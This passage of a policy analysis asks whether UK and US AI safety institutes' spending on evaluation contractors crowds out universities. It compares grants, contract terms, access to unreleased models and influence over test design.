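Most of the grants don't pay for the kind of testing that contractors do. The first scheme funded "systemic" safety, which means protecting hospitals, telecoms networks and other parts of society from the effects of AI. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* contrasts this with work on the models themselves, such as evaluating their harmful abilities. A few of the projects come close to testing, such as one at Oxford that covers evaluations of AI agents that work with operating systems.

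The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to the contractors' work. Academic institutions and nonprofits anywhere in the world can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects including cyberattacks and misuse.

Researchers applied for far more grants than the institute awarded. More than 300 applicants competed for the 20 systemic safety grants, and the Alignment Project received over 800 applications. Both programmes rejected over 90% of applications. The £5 million that DSIT committed to Rethink Priorities could have paid for 25 more systemic safety grants at the maximum amount.

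This is the best argument that contracting costs universities money, but it holds only if DSIT would otherwise have spent the money on grants, and DSIT might have hired more staff instead. Another £6.9 million, about 31% of the UK total, went to Prolific for recruiting study participants and to Capgemini for developing the market for evaluations, jobs that universities would rarely compete for.

The balance between contractors and academic researchers could change. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's first awards, it planned to open another round in the summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

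American universities stand to lose less funding to contractors because the US institute spends little on outside testing. If NIST divided the probable $3 million limit on its chemistry and biology agreements among 40 universities over five years, each would get $15,000 a year.

### Access to unreleased models

Academics can work with the institutes in several ways, but few of these are likely to involve an unreleased model.

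| Route | Money | Access to unreleased models | Influence over tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants (UK) | Up to £200,000 | None promised | Little, because most projects don't test models |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 | None promised | Possible, if the institute uses the results |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £50,000 to £1 million | None promised | Little, because the subject is alignment |
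| NIST AI Consortium (US) | None | None promised | Advice on methods and draft standards |
| Work for a contractor | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer agrees | Usually limited to one task |
| A job at an institute | Salary | Likely for some staff | Potentially large |

The Alignment Project offers researchers computing time and API credits for models that developers already sell. The Challenge Fund may provide computing power in some cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

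Joining the UK institute's staff is probably the best way for an academic to work with unreleased models. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, and its technical staff include people who came from Oxford. This hiring could hurt university research more than contracting does, because a university that loses a good researcher also loses their teaching and future projects.

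It is unclear whether contractors have better access to models than academics do. None of the published UK contracts shows that a supplier tested an unreleased model, and in both the UK and the US, developers decide who gets access to unreleased models.

Researchers who complain about access mostly criticise developers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) criticises academic partnerships in which companies must approve access and tightly restrict it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers largely control who tests their models, what the testers examine and which results become public. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could gain from wider access.

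Professional evaluators face similar limits. Companies increasingly rely on them but typically give them little technical information and too little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

Academics also depend on developers for access to released models. *After the Award* (2026) examines ten programmes that give researchers access to AI models or computing power, six of which belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. A professor whose work depends on free credits from Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass the company, just as a contractor might.

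In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then formed a partnership with Accenture, which owns Faculty, to create an evaluation business. A company therefore seems likely to get some of the closest access, but the choice was Anthropic's, not a government institute's. Government contracting may have helped indirectly, since working for the UK institute gave Faculty experience that few university groups could match.

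### Influence over what the institutes test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes between setting an evaluation's rules and supplying tasks that fit them. Whoever sets the rules decides what counts as harm and how to score the answers, so people who supply tasks can contribute a lot to a test without deciding what it measures.

In 2025, several countries' AI institutes held a joint test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

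Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Some of the researchers designed their own evaluations but depended on others for computers, funding or models. None of these had more than partial independence.

Most contractors have little influence by this standard. Deloitte writes chemistry and biology questions for the UK institute, which gives it detailed guidance for each piece of work. Pattern Labs had more influence because it planned a full set of cyber evaluations. FAR.AI's consortium also has more influence because it helps the European AI Office set thresholds for dangerous abilities.

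No university is known to have a role like either of those. This is the best evidence that academics lack influence, but it doesn't show that they had any before the contractors arrived. The UK institute was new, so nobody had planned its tests before.

American academics can give advice formally through a consortium that NIST set up alongside the US institute. Blumenthal reported in *USC Viterbi Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* that the University of Southern California (USC) had joined the consortium along with about 30 other universities. About 40 of the roughly 190 members on NIST's October 2026 list are universities, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon, but USC isn't on it.

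The consortium's six groups work on subjects such as evaluation methods, draft standards, and chemical and biological security. Scale AI, Deloitte, Pattern Labs and the main American developers are also members. A contractor can therefore both advise NIST through the consortium and build tests for the institute, while the universities only advise.

It is hard to tell whether anyone acts on the universities' advice. NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In December 2024, NIST described work on evaluations, red teaming and other subjects, but only in general terms. NIST expected the consortium to become fully active again in August 2026 after a quiet period.

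NIST can choose which members join any national security research groups and can impose extra security rules, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

Some academics are pleased with their role in the UK. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who advises the Alignment Project, called its research "a crucial investment" in preventing harmful AI behaviour. The institute published this praise on the project's website, so it is weak evidence of what rejected applicants think. The institute has acknowledged that it may overlook good researchers. One aim of its systemic safety grants was to fund groups it knew little about or had "so far underestimated".

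### Do the contract terms keep universities out?

Short contracts are a serious obstacle for universities. The first two contracts with Faculty lasted two and three months, and the first with Pattern Labs lasted less than three. A university that needs a new researcher has to advertise the job, hold interviews and often wait for the successful candidate to leave another post, so the contract could be over before the researcher starts.

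Academics would have trouble with the UK AI Security Institute's pace even if it replaced every contract with a grant, because its grants also have short timelines. One applicant to the Alignment Project complained that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anyone. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly.

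FAR.AI's EU contract lasts three years, which is long enough to recruit a researcher and finish a substantial project. Even the shorter EU contracts usually last at least a year, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*. Yet neither of the two European teams with known members includes a university, so short contracts can't fully explain why universities are missing.

Limits on publishing may be a bigger deterrent, because academic careers depend on publications. A young researcher who spends a year writing secret test questions may have nothing to show the next employer. The Alignment Project's applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their publications, which suggests the worry is common.

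The systemic safety grants have nearly the opposite rule. Recipients own their work but must make every reasonable effort to share the results with the public, and must release any software under an open-source licence. The institute couldn't keep a test secret on those terms, so it has a good reason to use contracts for secret tests. But it could offer those contracts to universities as well as firms.

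The American consortium also restricts what its members say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members can describe their participation only in wording that NIST provides, and must send NIST drafts of outside articles, such as opinion pieces, for clearance. The fixed wording applies to statements about the consortium, not to a university's own research, but it would be awkward for a professor who wanted to criticise how the consortium works.

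Security rules can be hard to meet for a university department where students and visitors share computers. But Cyber Essentials, the standard DSIT planned to require, is fairly basic, so the rules don't exclude universities altogether. MIT and Carnegie Mellon even run research centres that do classified work for the US government.

Imperial's company won its contract through one of the UK's approved-supplier lists, so the lists don't exclude universities either. However, a biology professor may not know these lists exist, whereas a company that sells to government probably checks them every week. Universities had no chance to bid for the direct awards, which total nearly £3 million, or about 13% of the value of UK contracts with published prices.

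### Would universities have done the work anyway?

Defenders of contracting can argue that contractors do work most academics would turn down, such as Deloitte's job of writing test questions to the institute's instructions. Few professors would want to spend months on this if they couldn't publish the results.

The institute's stated reasons for contracting fit this argument but don't prove it, because none of them explains why a university couldn't do the work. DSIT wanted "flexibility and pace" from Capgemini, according to Contracts Finder (2025), and "expertise and capacity" from RAND Europe for its cyber studies. It hired Smarter Society because it wanted many more evaluations.

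Universities would probably have wanted some of the other contracts. Imperial's trial shows that a university can run a human uplift study for the institute, so another university might have run RAND Europe's cyber studies. Faculty's survey of attacks and safeguards sounds like the review articles academics often write.

The most plausible case of displacement is RAND Europe's contract to track AI risks in critical infrastructure. The contract was worth £348,959, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. The institute was already using its systemic safety grants to pay universities to study similar risks. Researchers at Leeds, for example, got one to study how AI agents behave in telecoms. The institute could have offered the infrastructure work as another grant, although it may have wanted results in six months.

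Contracts aren't always faster than grants. The Challenge Fund's timetable allows about eight to ten weeks from application to funding decision. Faculty started its safeguards survey eight weeks after bidding closed, according to Contracts Finder, and RAND Europe took five months to start its cyber studies. But a firm with specialists on staff can begin at once, while a professor with a new grant may still have to hire someone.

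### What evidence would show displacement?

Universities' share of UK contract money could be only 1% because they lost the other competitions or because they didn't enter them. DSIT could help settle this by publishing how many bids universities made and why the unsuccessful ones failed. If well-qualified universities kept losing because they couldn't start within two weeks, the contract terms would be shutting them out. If universities didn't bid, DSIT would need to ask them why.

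The institute could also publish how much it gives universities each year for model testing, separately from grants on other subjects. If that amount fell while spending on contractors rose, it would suggest displacement, especially if internal budgets showed officials moving money from universities to contractors.

Researchers could also compare how academic research has grown in subjects with and without testing contracts. The UK institute began buying cyber tests in 2023 but has no known contract devoted to persuasion. Suppose British universities had ten projects on each subject in 2023, and by 2026 they had 12 on cyber and 20 on persuasion. Cyber would have gained eight fewer projects than persuasion. Contractors might have taken work that universities would otherwise have done, or developers might have hired away the cyber researchers, so the comparison would need to cover several subjects.

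The institute's lists of who may see each unreleased model would help show whether contractors are displacing academics from access. Displacement would be clear if a developer allowed only ten outsiders and the institute gave a contractor a place it had planned to give an academic. Records of who proposed each test and which proposals the institute accepted would show whether contractors' ideas were replacing those of academics.
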